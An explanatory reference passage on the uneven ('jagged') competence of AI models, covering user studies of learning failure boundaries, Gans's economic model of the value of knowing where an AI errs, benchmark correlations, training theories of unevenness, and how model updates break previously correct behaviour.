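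They applied this to 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill each one needs. For GPT-3.5, five skills passed the test and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill passed, and it accounted for 11.2%. They left out one skill on which accuracy was 0%, which would have been the easiest to teach. A user who memorised the GPT-4o rule would still have no warning about nearly nine tenths of its errors. Other ways of sorting the problems might produce better rules, but automatic methods for finding them, including the one from the 2023 study, gave mixed results.

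Stringham and colleagues then ran their own user study. People who had learned the failure patterns got better at predicting when the model would be wrong, but the accuracy of people working with the model didn't improve. These results are compatible, because knowing that a model can't solve an equation doesn't help someone who can't solve it either. Marvin's workers had a button that always produced the right answer, which most people don't have. Knowing where a model fails is therefore much more useful to someone who can turn to a colleague, a textbook or a calculator.

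Explaining how a system works seems less useful than explaining where it fails, and may even do harm. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a video on how to use the tool, and half watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the tool's suggestions. The second group understood the tool better and found it easier to use, but they accepted more of the flawed suggestions and handed in letters with more grammatical errors.

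Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the tool made people trust it too much. That would fit the BCG experiment, where training didn't help the consultants with the brand case either. But in an eight-person pilot for the cover letter study, the better-informed group accepted flawed suggestions at half the rate of the other group. With such inconsistent results from small samples, the safest conclusion is that general instruction doesn't reliably make people more careful.

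### Which boundaries people have learned

In these experiments, people learned a boundary through practice when they could see which side a task was on, the AI behaved consistently on at least one side, and they quickly found out whether they had been right. Marvin's small circles met all three conditions. With the blue and green maths problems, the AI was inconsistent on both sides, getting a third of each wrong, but the problems' borders showed people exactly which two groups to compare. Marvin's workers had to discover the groups themselves, which may be why they didn't learn the boundary when the AI was inconsistent on both sides.

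With real models, users are therefore most likely to learn skill boundaries that they can recognise at a glance, such as whether a question includes a photograph. If a boundary depends on wording or chance, users would probably do as badly as they did with Marvin's noisiest version, however long they practised.

It is harder to judge from this evidence whether people learn boundaries between fields. Vafa and colleagues found that people already generalise by subject, so a field boundary ought to be fairly easy to learn if a model really has one. But none of these experiments followed people as they learned, through use, that a model was good in one field and poor in another. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

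It wouldn't be difficult to test whether people can learn, without being told, that an AI is more reliable in one field than another. Participants could get advice on law and biology from a model that is 95% accurate in one field and 70% accurate in the other. Half would get feedback on whether the advice was correct, and some people in each half would also be told the model's accuracy in each field. The experiment would also show how much less practice people need when they have those figures.

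## What unmarked unreliability costs in Gans's model

Telling people where an AI is reliable takes work, so it helps to know how much they would gain from the information. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a way to calculate this. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, compares a user who knows only how good an AI is on average with one who can see how far off it is likely to be on each task. The model is purely theoretical, so its numbers illustrate how the loss from lacking this information arises but don't measure it for any real system.

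### A line of questions

The setting comes from Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, who used it to study how scientists choose what to research. Every question is a point on a line, and its right answer is a number. You could think of the best dose of a drug for patients of different ages. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, but the answer wanders at random as you move along the line. The difference between two answers averages zero and has a variance equal to the distance between the questions. (Mathematicians call such a path Brownian motion.)

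The AI has the exact answer at some points, which lie scattered at random with an average density of λ points per unit of line. Between two known points, it draws a straight line from one answer to the other and reads off its guess. On these assumptions no other method would do better. For a question at a distance d into a gap of length X, the average squared error of the guess is:

σ² = d(X − d) / X

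This error variance is zero at both ends of the gap, rises to X/4 in the middle and averages X/6 over the whole gap. It measures how far off an answer is likely to be, whereas reliability in the usual sense is how often answers are correct.

Someone who uses the AI's answer gets an average payoff of:

1 − σ²/q

The variable q is the user's tolerance for error, so a low q means high stakes. A user who doesn't use the AI gets 0. If σ² is 0.2, a user with a q of 1 gains 0.8 from the answer, while a user with a q of 0.1 loses 1.

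In Carnehl and Schneider's version, society can see σ² for every question and takes no action when σ² exceeds q. In Gans's model, the user can't see σ².

### Why users land in the long gaps

Known points are 1/λ apart on average, but a random task falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ. This is the inspection paradox, and it happens because long gaps take up more of the line. Since the points are completely random, the average distance from the task to the nearest point on its right is 1/λ wherever the task is. The same is true on its left, and the length of the gap is the sum of the two distances.

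Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. Short spans are safe and long ones sag. An engineer would correctly say the average span is 5 metres. But somebody crossing spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres, they should stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's average is below that limit.

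The multiplier on the average length is 1.36 for the bridge's spans and 2 for the gaps between random points, because the random gaps vary more. In general, the multiplier is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their average. CV is 3/5, or 0.6, for the bridge and exactly 1 for random points.

The average error now follows in one step. A gap of length X has an average error variance of X/6, and the average task sits in a gap of length 2/λ:

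average σ² = (2/λ) / 6 = 1/(3λ)

So a user who can't see local error gets 1 − 1/(3λq) on average from using the AI for everything, and should use it only if 3λq is at least 1. The quantity 3λq, which Gans calls R, is the user's tolerance divided by the AI's average error.

A company could easily get this decision wrong. If it tests the AI on one question from each gap, it will find an average error of 1/(6λ), half the average error its workers will encounter. It will then adopt the AI once R reaches 0.5, but its workers will lose on average until R reaches 1. Gans suggests that this is why firms buy AI because of good benchmark scores and then hear complaints from staff.

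That explanation works only if benchmarks count every gap equally. A test that samples tasks in proportion to how often workers meet them doesn't have this bias. Workers may also use AI mostly for things it does well, in which case a benchmark could make it look worse than it is in use. The National Bureau of Economic Research version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), claims more narrowly that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

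### What it is worth to see the error

Gans calls a user perfectly calibrated if they can see σ² before each task and use the AI only when σ² is no larger than q. "Sighted" is a better word, because ordinary calibration is a weaker condition. An AI that attached the same average error to every answer would be right about its errors on average, but that wouldn't help the user choose between tasks.

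A sighted user relies on the AI throughout any gap shorter than 4q, but only near the ends of a longer one. If q is 1, a gap of length 8 is usable for about 1.17 units at each end and unusable for the 5.66 units in between.

Gans's formulas give these values, where 1 would be the gain from an AI that never made errors:

| R = 3λq | Blind user's gain | Sighted user's gain | Share of tasks on which the sighted user relies on the AI |
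|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.21 | 41% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2.4 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Over 99% |

When R is 1, the AI's better answers add 0.34 per task on average and its worse answers subtract 0.34, so the blind user gains nothing. The sighted user keeps the gain and avoids the loss. A user who doesn't know where the AI is unreliable therefore loses about a third of what a perfect AI would be worth.

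Sight is worth the most at exactly this point, because a much worse AI gives few good answers to pick out and a much better one gives few bad answers to avoid. Gans concludes that human checking is most valuable when a system is almost good enough. Improving the model can also benefit only the sighted user. If R rises from 0.6 to 1, the sighted user gains another 0.12, but the blind user still refuses the AI and gains nothing.

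The same logic applies to paying an AI to think for longer. Gans treats the extra thinking as a second, noisy estimate with an error variance of v, which reduces the error from σ² to σ²v/(σ² + v). If v is 0.25, thinking longer reduces an error of 1 to 0.2, but an error of 0.1 only to 0.07. A sighted user can pay for longer thinking on just the hard tasks, while a blind user has to pay for it on every task or none.

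### More knowledge, same shape

Gans represents a bigger or better-trained AI by a higher density of known points, λ. Adding a known point never increases the error anywhere, because it splits one gap into two shorter ones and leaves the rest unchanged. Doubling λ halves the average error.

But doubling the density leaves the relative spread of the gaps unchanged. For random points, the standard deviation of the gap lengths equals their average at every density. Gaps three times the average length are as common after the doubling as before, and the gap around a random task still has an expected length of twice the average.

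So density and tolerance matter only through their product. Suppose density doubles, and people respond by giving the AI tasks on which they can tolerate only half as much error. R stays the same, so they run into intolerable errors just as often as before. This could be one reason people keep being surprised when much better systems fail. For someone whose tasks and stakes don't change, though, failures become rarer as density rises. The share of tasks with intolerable error falls from 39% when R is 1 to 8% when R is 2.4.

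The shape stays fixed because the new points land at random. Builders could do better by choosing where to put them. Suppose the bridge gets one extra pylon for every 10 metres. Putting it in the middle of the 2-metre span would reduce the average span under a walker's feet from 6.8 metres to 6.6, while putting it in the middle of the 8-metre span would reduce it to 3.6. Both bridges would have the same number of pylons, and so the same average span, but only the second would be safe enough for the walker who can tolerate 6 metres.

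Gans therefore advises developers to fill the longest gap first. Developers who look for failures and train on them do something similar, and measured trends in jaggedness can show whether it works.

### What a map by field would be worth

Carnehl and Schneider meant their line to represent questions within a single mature discipline, such as how proteins fold. Comparing fields requires a separate line for each. The two-field example that follows is this reference's own extension of Gans's model.

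Suppose half of a city official's questions are about mathematics, where λ is 4, and half are about housing policy, where λ is 1. The official's tolerance, q, is 0.2 for both subjects.

| | Mathematics | Housing policy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 3λq | 2.4 | 0.6 | |
| Average error, 1/(3λ) | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.208 |
| Gain from using the AI on every question | 0.583 | −0.667 | −0.042 |
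| Gain from seeing the error on each question | 0.610 | 0.214 | 0.412 |

An official who knows only the overall average error, 0.208, rejects the AI because the error is slightly more than 0.2, which is worth 0. With a map by field, the official uses the AI for all the mathematics and none of the housing policy, which is worth half of 0.583, or about 0.29. A map by task is worth about 0.41.

Two labels therefore provide about 71% of the value of a complete map. With only the labels, an official doesn't use the AI for any housing questions, while one with the complete map would use it for 41% of them. This accounts for 0.107 of the 0.120 difference in value between the two maps, and accepting bad answers in mathematics accounts for the other 0.013. People who discount everything a chemist says about medicine likewise reject some correct advice along with the wrong advice.

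The blind official only narrowly rejected the AI, but the labels would be valuable even if the official had accepted it. With a q of 0.21, the blind official would accept the AI and gain less than 0.01, while a map by field would be worth 0.30.

The value of a map by field depends much more on the fields being different. If the density λ were 1.6 in both, the overall average error would still be 0.208, but the official would reject the AI in each field. A map by field would then be worth nothing, while a map by task would still be worth about 0.33. Field labels would also be worthless if the AI were good enough to use for everything in both fields. A label is useful only if it changes what the user does, which at q = 0.2 requires λ to be above about 1.67 in one field and below it in the other.

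### Why learning the map is slow

If nobody supplies a map, users have to make one by checking answers. In Gans's account of this, each check gives a noisy reading of the AI's error on one task, which also tells the user something about similar tasks. The user always checks the task they are least sure about. Let m be the user's largest remaining uncertainty, measured as a variance, after t checks. Once m has fallen to the noise level of a single check, which happens at check t₀, it obeys:

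m ≤ 4nγ / (t − t₀)

Here n is the noise variance of a single check, and γ is the most that t checks could reveal about the whole map. Doubling the number of checks would roughly halve the limit on m if γ stayed constant, but γ grows with t, and grows faster when tasks differ in more ways or when reliability changes more abruptly between them.

For a standard family of maps, γ grows roughly as t^(d/(2ν + d)), where d is the number of ways in which tasks can differ and ν measures how smooth the map is. For a rough map with ν = ½, halving the limit on m takes about 4 times as many checks if tasks differ in one way, and about 2,000 times as many if they differ in ten. This fits the common experience that people soon learn what an AI can do with a fixed template, but not what it can do with open-ended requests.

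Gans calls the result a speed limit on mastery, which is a little misleading. The formula caps the remaining uncertainty, so it guarantees a minimum speed of learning and allows faster learning. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, showed that the growth rate for γ on rough maps is close to exact, so the guarantee's weakness doesn't come from an overestimate of γ. But a real map might have a simple pattern, like Marvin's failures on small circles, that isn't built into this family of maps, and users could then learn it much faster.

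In other ways, Gans's user is better off than real users, who often can't check an answer at all. Those with the most at stake also avoid tasks they think are unsafe, so they never find out whether the AI can do them. Gans calls this an abstention trap. Suppose the official gave up on AI housing advice two years ago, and a new version is good at it. If the official tries only tasks unlike housing policy, they won't discover the improvement, and it will be worth exactly zero. Gans's proof assumes that updates never make an AI worse at anything. If they sometimes do, the official has more reason to be careful.

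Learning an average for each field is far easier than learning the whole map. If the official checks randomly chosen housing questions, twice as many checks halve the variance of the estimated average, however many ways the questions can differ. A map by field is cruder than a map by task, but it's one that a person or a small organisation could realistically make. (Good methods of estimating reliability matter here too, since a handful of checks can mislead.)

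### Which results depend on the assumptions

Real tasks don't lie on a line, but Gans shows that the inspection paradox holds in any number of dimensions, because sparse regions still take up more room than dense ones. The factor of 2 and the average error of 1/(3λ) don't generally hold beyond one dimension, so the exact rule that 3λq must be at least 1 doesn't either.

Completely random coverage is also a special case. For other patterns on a line, the average error is (1 + CV²)/(6λ). Perfectly even spacing would halve the error found under random coverage and remove the paradox. If a few gaps are enormous, the average error can be infinite. A blind user should then refuse the AI however tolerant they are, even though it might answer most questions well.

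The advantage of seeing errors holds more generally. As long as seeing them costs nothing, someone who can refuse bad answers never does worse than someone who can't, whatever the pattern of gaps. The figure of 0.34 is specific to random points on a line. A noisy warning would be worth less, and a user who had to pay more than 0.34 per task for a perfect warning would be better off without the AI.

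The payoff formula also matters because it penalises a few terrible errors no more than many moderate ones with the same average squared error. Gans also considers users for whom large errors do disproportionate damage, such as by causing a lawsuit. When the stakes are high enough, these users prefer an AI that is worse on average but has fewer long gaps.

A less obvious limit is that the model's error isn't very jagged. Moving 0.01 along the line changes σ² by at most 0.01, so the error forms a row of humps with no sudden jumps. This suits failures that depend on the field or skill a question needs, but not failures that depend on wording, unless a small rewording counts as a long move. The model also leaves out chance errors, because its AI always gives the same answer to the same question. Adding an equal amount of random error to every task would hurt both users, and neither could use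 sight to identify the answers it had spoiled.

Gans's model assumes that the AI makes the best possible use of what it has learned, which is the assumption most likely to fail for real systems. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small neural networks on an invented game in which the right prediction was always known. Each board produced five totals. The right prediction depended on whether the first total was low, medium or high, and on what had happened on earlier boards.

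There are only 24,435 possible sets of totals, and training used about five million games, so coverage had hardly any gaps. The networks did extremely well on average but still misread some boards, and these errors clustered near the cutoffs between low, medium and high. In Gans's model, errors occur where known points are sparse, but in this game they appeared where the right answer changes abruptly.

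Tsiokos also gave some networks the exact totals, so they didn't have to work them out. The networks misread between 0 and 2 boards in one format, but between 10 and 317 in another format with the same information. These networks are tiny, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. If they do, filling the gaps in an AI's training data won't remove all its failures, and a map that shows only where the data is thin will miss some of them.

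## Whether the boundaries fade as AI capability broadens

AI is improving in many domains at once, so a system's weak spots may soon disappear, which would make mapping them a waste of effort. Whether they do depends on the standard used. A system can fall short of its own best performance, of the best human in the field, or of what the task demands, and progress affects these gaps differently.

### What the system falls short of

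Suppose a company tests an AI system on three tasks, then tests a new version two years later. These results are invented:

| Task | AI, year 1 | AI, year 3 | Best human | Accuracy the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking proofs | 92% | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Setting drug doses | 80% | 96% | 94% | 99.5% |
| Forecasting rents | 55% | 75% | 70% | 80% |

In year 1, the AI is worse than the best human at setting doses and forecasting rents. By year 3 it beats the best human at everything, so the boundary measured against humans has vanished. But the AI is still much worse at forecasting rents than at proofs, with a gap of 24 points, down from 37. It also still falls short of what setting doses and forecasting rents require.

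The gap below a system's own best matters to anyone who judges it by its most impressive work, like the official who spent a month watching it prove theorems. Whether to ask somebody else depends on the gap below the best human. Whether to act on the answer depends on the gap below what the stakes demand, so this gap marks the competence boundary in the strict sense. For example, getting 96% of doses right would be an excellent score on a pharmacology quiz but alarmingly low in a hospital.

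Headlines about AI beating experts concern only the human boundary. They can all be true while the other two gaps stay open.

### Scores that rise together

The main reason to expect the boundaries to fade is that AI models tend to get better at everything together. Epoch AI ranked models on more than a dozen benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agree, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in maths therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as its rank on another maths test.

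This agreement makes the Epoch Capabilities Index possible. For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses an S-shaped curve to convert a model's index into an expected score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single number leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variation.

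The next-best sum was only borderline significant, but models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks and comparatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Models' scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because newer models are better at almost everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed this effect by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the share of variation explained by a single general factor fell from 90% to 77%, which is still more than the 40% to 60% that psychologists typically find in people. So a model that does well for its release date on one benchmark tends to do so on the others.

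The differences that remain seem to follow the kind of task more than the subject. After the correction, scores on school maths problems correlated most strongly with scores on short programming exercises (0.90), and competition maths correlated with PhD-level science questions (0.86). The weakest correlation was between school maths and the science questions (0.47). With only 19 models this is just a hint, but it fits the idea that the differences are better described by skill than by subject.

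However, a shared factor doesn't mean the gaps are closing. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 in maths, and 10, 20 and 30 in reading diagrams. The correlation is perfect, and one number per model describes everything, yet the gap between the two skills grows from 40 points to 60. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a real example of such a gap. A Google model won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. (Newer models may well have caught up on clocks.)

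Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to confirm a change.

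### A gap can close in a year

Individual gaps in AI ability can close very fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard maths problems on which the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%. That score is from a revised version of the test, but the revision hardly explains such a large rise.

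GPT-6 Astra also did well on the visual puzzles that had made Gemini 2.5 Pro's abilities look so uneven. It scored 98.5%, about 1.5 standard deviations above the human average.

A model can close a gap on a benchmark and still show it in practice. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI ran the test with its own software, which it says better matches real use. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports a score of 62.7% with the benchmark's standard testing software. If OpenAI is right, the higher score is the relevant one for people who use its software, but others may still encounter the gap.

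OpenAI also reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a version built from flaws found in the previous three months, the same model scored 39%. OpenAI built that version because of concerns that models had already been exposed to the older flaws, though the newer ones may simply be harder. The company's previous model scored 5.5% on the new version, so there was real progress.

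Morris and colleagues show how their jaggedness index could track changes like these over time. It falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, because the visual score rose by 1.49 standard deviations and the maths score by only 0.30. This fall doesn't show whether AI competence is becoming more even overall, because with two tasks the index is half the distance between two scores, and a different choice of tasks could have made it rise.

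The tests also have ceilings that push the index down. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on the maths contest and 1.57 above it on the visual puzzles. Any model with full marks on both would get an index of 0.47, however uneven its abilities beyond those tests. Clipping the scores at 3 has a similar effect, since a model that beat nearly every human at every task would get an index of 0 even if it made a hundred times as many mistakes in one domain as in another. The index is therefore good at detecting boundaries relative to human performance, but poor at detecting differences between domains that remain once those boundaries have gone.

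### Work that is hard to simulate

Developers improve reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good marks. This is easiest when a computer can do the marking. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may make models' abilities more jagged, because it pushes models towards specific goals.

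Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: its capabilities index, a maths index, and the length of task that models can complete half the time. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures draw heavily on programming and maths, where computers can check the answers, and Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. It had no comparable long-running measures for other work, so the evidence doesn't show whether progress there lagged.

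WeirdML, the measure that showed no speed-up, is also a programming test. A speed-up could have gone unnoticed, because there is only about a year of earlier data to compare with. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that recent training has neglected such conditions. If that is right, training can leave gaps within the fields it focuses on as well as between fields.

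The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, gives a reason to expect lasting gaps. Roboticists use the term "sim-to-real gap" for cases where a robot learns a skill in simulation but can't perform it in the real world. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk almost entirely in simulation, fitting years of practice into a few hours, and the real robot could walk straight away. Hammering a nail is much harder to teach this way. The floor stays still as a robot walks, but a hammer shifts and slips in the hand, and a small error in the simulated friction can produce a technique that fails with a real hammer.

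Lee thinks office work has the same problem. Programming languages have exact rules, and a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so practice in those areas carries over well to real work. But nearly every white-collar profession involves dealing with other people and the wider world, which nobody knows how to simulate properly. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt most other professions in 2027 or 2028, though many people expect it to.

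This would put the boundary between tasks within a profession. A lawyer's search for precedents is fairly easy to check automatically, but persuading a nervous client to settle is not. "Don't trust AI on law" would therefore be too broad a rule, as "trust AI on consulting" was.

One objection is that models are also improving quickly at office work. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for the company's previous model. Lee could fairly reply that a benchmark of office work is itself a simulation, but that makes Lee's claim hard to test with benchmarks. Trials on a workplace's own tasks are better evidence, and Epoch AI's trials with its staff's work do show models doing worst where a task needs judgment.

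Lee's argument also gives more reason to expect a delay than a permanent gap. In robotics, companies can pay people to demonstrate a task, or let an imperfect robot learn on the job by trial and error. Lee calls these methods slower and more expensive, but not impossible. AI companies have a great deal of money and many customers whose work could supply examples, so they may still close gaps that simulation can't.

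### How training makes a system uneven

Epoch AI's post on "Claudiness" describes two possible reasons why scores would rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

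In the deep world, weak spots that nobody has noticed would shrink along with the others, while in the contingent world they would stay until somebody found them and paid to fix them. Claude's distinctive profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, according to the post, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, develop a theory that fits the contingent world. Training changes a network in many small steps, each of which reduces its error on the training objective. They define the share of a step that goes to skill i as:

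Eᵢ = |⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨∇Cⱼ, g⟩|

Here g is the gradient of the training error, so each step moves the network in the opposite direction. The term ∇Cᵢ is the direction that would improve skill i fastest. The product ⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩ is large in magnitude when a step along g affects the skill a lot and zero when it has no effect. The shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one skill leaves less for the others.

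Some skills get very little because the objective barely rewards them. Suppose the objective mostly rewards predicting the next word and gives a small weight, ε, to long-range consistency. A skill that depends mainly on consistency improves per step by at most about:

η(δ + εM)

In this formula, η is the step size, δ is how much the skill benefits from practice at next-word prediction, and M is how much it benefits from practice at consistency. If δ is 0.01, ε is 0.02 and M is 1, the skill improves by at most 0.03η. A skill that next-word practice improves at a rate of 1 would gain η, over 30 times as much. Training for twice as long roughly doubles both gains, so the ratio stays the same. This is why Shu and Wei expect that making a model bigger won't by itself remove its unevenness. Adding an objective that directly rewards the neglected skill can help, though it may hold back other skills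 unless they share some of the same mechanisms.

The theory's central result is almost true by definition, because a skill's share of a step is roughly its share of the total improvement in that step, so uneven shares lead to uneven gains. The theory also measures jaggedness by how much the gains vary rather than the final levels, so training that mostly helped the weakest skills would count as jagged even though it made the system's skills more even. In practice, strong skills also reach a ceiling, since no score can exceed 100%, and this gives slower-improving skills time to catch up. Shu and Wei tested none of this on a real system, but they propose measuring the shares early in training to see whether they predict later unevenness.

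A small experiment shows the role of training data more concretely. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which you slide numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled puzzles that were not in its training data. But it failed on a puzzle that was one move from finished, and on one that was already solved, where it made a few moves and then tried to shift a tile that couldn't move. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

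The model was weak on the puzzles people find easiest because random scrambling almost never produces them. Only about one arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training examples probably included none or one. This particular gap would presumably be simple to fix by adding easy puzzles to the training data, but someone would first have to think of testing the model on one.

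Even a system with the right data may learn only the parts its task requires. In the invented game that Tsiokos used, only the first of a board's five totals affected the prediction. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal state, recovered that total 97% to 98% of the time, but recovered the other four only 5% to 10% of the time. Training can also damage abilities a network already has. When Tsiokos started with a network that computed every total exactly, a single update meant to improve predictions introduced errors unless Tsiokos blocked it from reaching that network.

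These accounts all suggest that most gaps can be fixed once someone has found them, but that fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the next and may create another. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that it may be a passing stage, and that a sufficiently advanced system, perhaps a superintelligence, could direct its own learning and remove its relative weaknesses. It would have to recognise them first. Current models aren't good at this, at least on Epoch AI's tasks, where they preferred their own output to better human work.

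### When a learned discount goes out of date

Advice to discount an AI system's answers on a subject can become outdated when the developer releases an update, whereas similar advice about Pauling could last for decades. In July 2025 it was sensible not to rely on AI for very hard maths, but that advice was badly out of date 14 months later.

That mistake is overly cautious, and the user misses some good answers because of it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting, on each new model, any finding that AI agents can't do something. Findings that they can do something should be retested too, because an update may break something that used to work.

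*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor's trust is now misplaced.

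They tested the idea with Marvin, the simulated adviser from their assembly-line game. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the updated Marvin failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These workers did better after the update. Others got a version that failed on objects it used to get right, and they did worse than they would have with no update. They recovered only as they learned the new boundary from the result of each choice.

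Workers in the game gain 4 cents for accepting good advice and lose 16 for accepting bad advice, so an update that makes Marvin more accurate can still sharply reduce their earnings. A worker who had learned the old boundary perfectly would avoid the 20% of objects on which Marvin was wrong and earn 3.2 cents per object on average. In the worst case, an update cuts the errors to 15% but moves all of them to objects the worker trusts. If the worker keeps the old rule, they accept good advice on 65% of objects and bad advice on 15%, and average earnings fall to 0.2 cents.

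To see how much real systems change, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Researchers trained simple prediction systems on 200 examples, then trained replacements on 5,000. The replacements were always better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. A score of 0.40 means the new version gets wrong 60% of the cases the old version got right. Such a large jump in training data is an extreme update, so these scores probably exaggerate what happens when a mature product is updated.

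Language models also lose correct answers when developers update them, though the losses can be much smaller. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) looks at models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgments wrong that Llama 3 had got right. Llama 3 got 21.8% of the judgments wrong that Llama 3.1 got right, so the update was still an improvement overall.

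New versions of a model sometimes get worse at things users rely on but never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compares how well versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 meet particular requirements, and finds that performance declined in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements the instructions didn't state. One minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

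*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines whether signals available when a model answers can predict which answers an update is likely to break, and finds none that works universally. Without such a signal, users would have to retest the tasks they care about or rely on somebody who does.

Developers could also make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for getting something wrong that the old version got right. This raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy suffered. A developer trying to top a leaderboard has little reason to accept even a small loss, since leaderboards don't usually measure compatibility.

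### When no human does better

People could safely discount Pauling's claims about vitamin C because medical researchers knew more about it than he did. If an AI system outperformed every human in every field, "ask a doctor instead" would be bad advice, and the usual reason to discount the system's claims would no longer apply.

*On Jaggedness* (2026) points out that when a very uneven system's worst performance matches ours, its average must be well above ours. An AI that no longer did worse than people at anything would therefore probably be far ahead of them at most things, and its weakest areas could still be far below its best.

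The same essay describes a project that succeeds only if every task in it succeeds, with each task going to whoever is better at it:

chance of success = max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(hₙ, aₙ)

Suppose a project succeeds only if three tasks all succeed. A human has a 90% chance on each, and an AI has 99%, 99% and 60%. The human alone succeeds 73% of the time and the AI alone 59%, but together they succeed 88% of the time, because the human takes the third task. If the AI improves to 92% on that task, it is better than the human at all three, so the human no longer adds anything. The project then succeeds 90% of the time, and most of the remaining failures still come from the third task.

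There would still be a reason to discount the system's answers, based on its record and what is at stake. People already treat weather forecasts this way. Nobody can forecast better than the computer models by looking at the sky, either for tomorrow or for two weeks from now. People still trust the two-week forecast much less, and couples planning an outdoor wedding sensibly book a marquee in case it rains.

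Ballantyne's definition of an expert supports the same conclusion, because it requires enough evidence and skill, not just more than anyone else has. The world's best forecaster of 2050 rents may not be an expert on them, because there may be no experts. An AI system that outperformed every human could still be trespassing on such a question, in the sense that people trusted its answer because of its success on other questions.

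A user who discounts the answer no longer has a better human to consult, but may be able to run an experiment, compare systems that make different mistakes, choose an option that is easy to reverse, or wait. An official who doubted the advice on rent caps could try one in a single district first.

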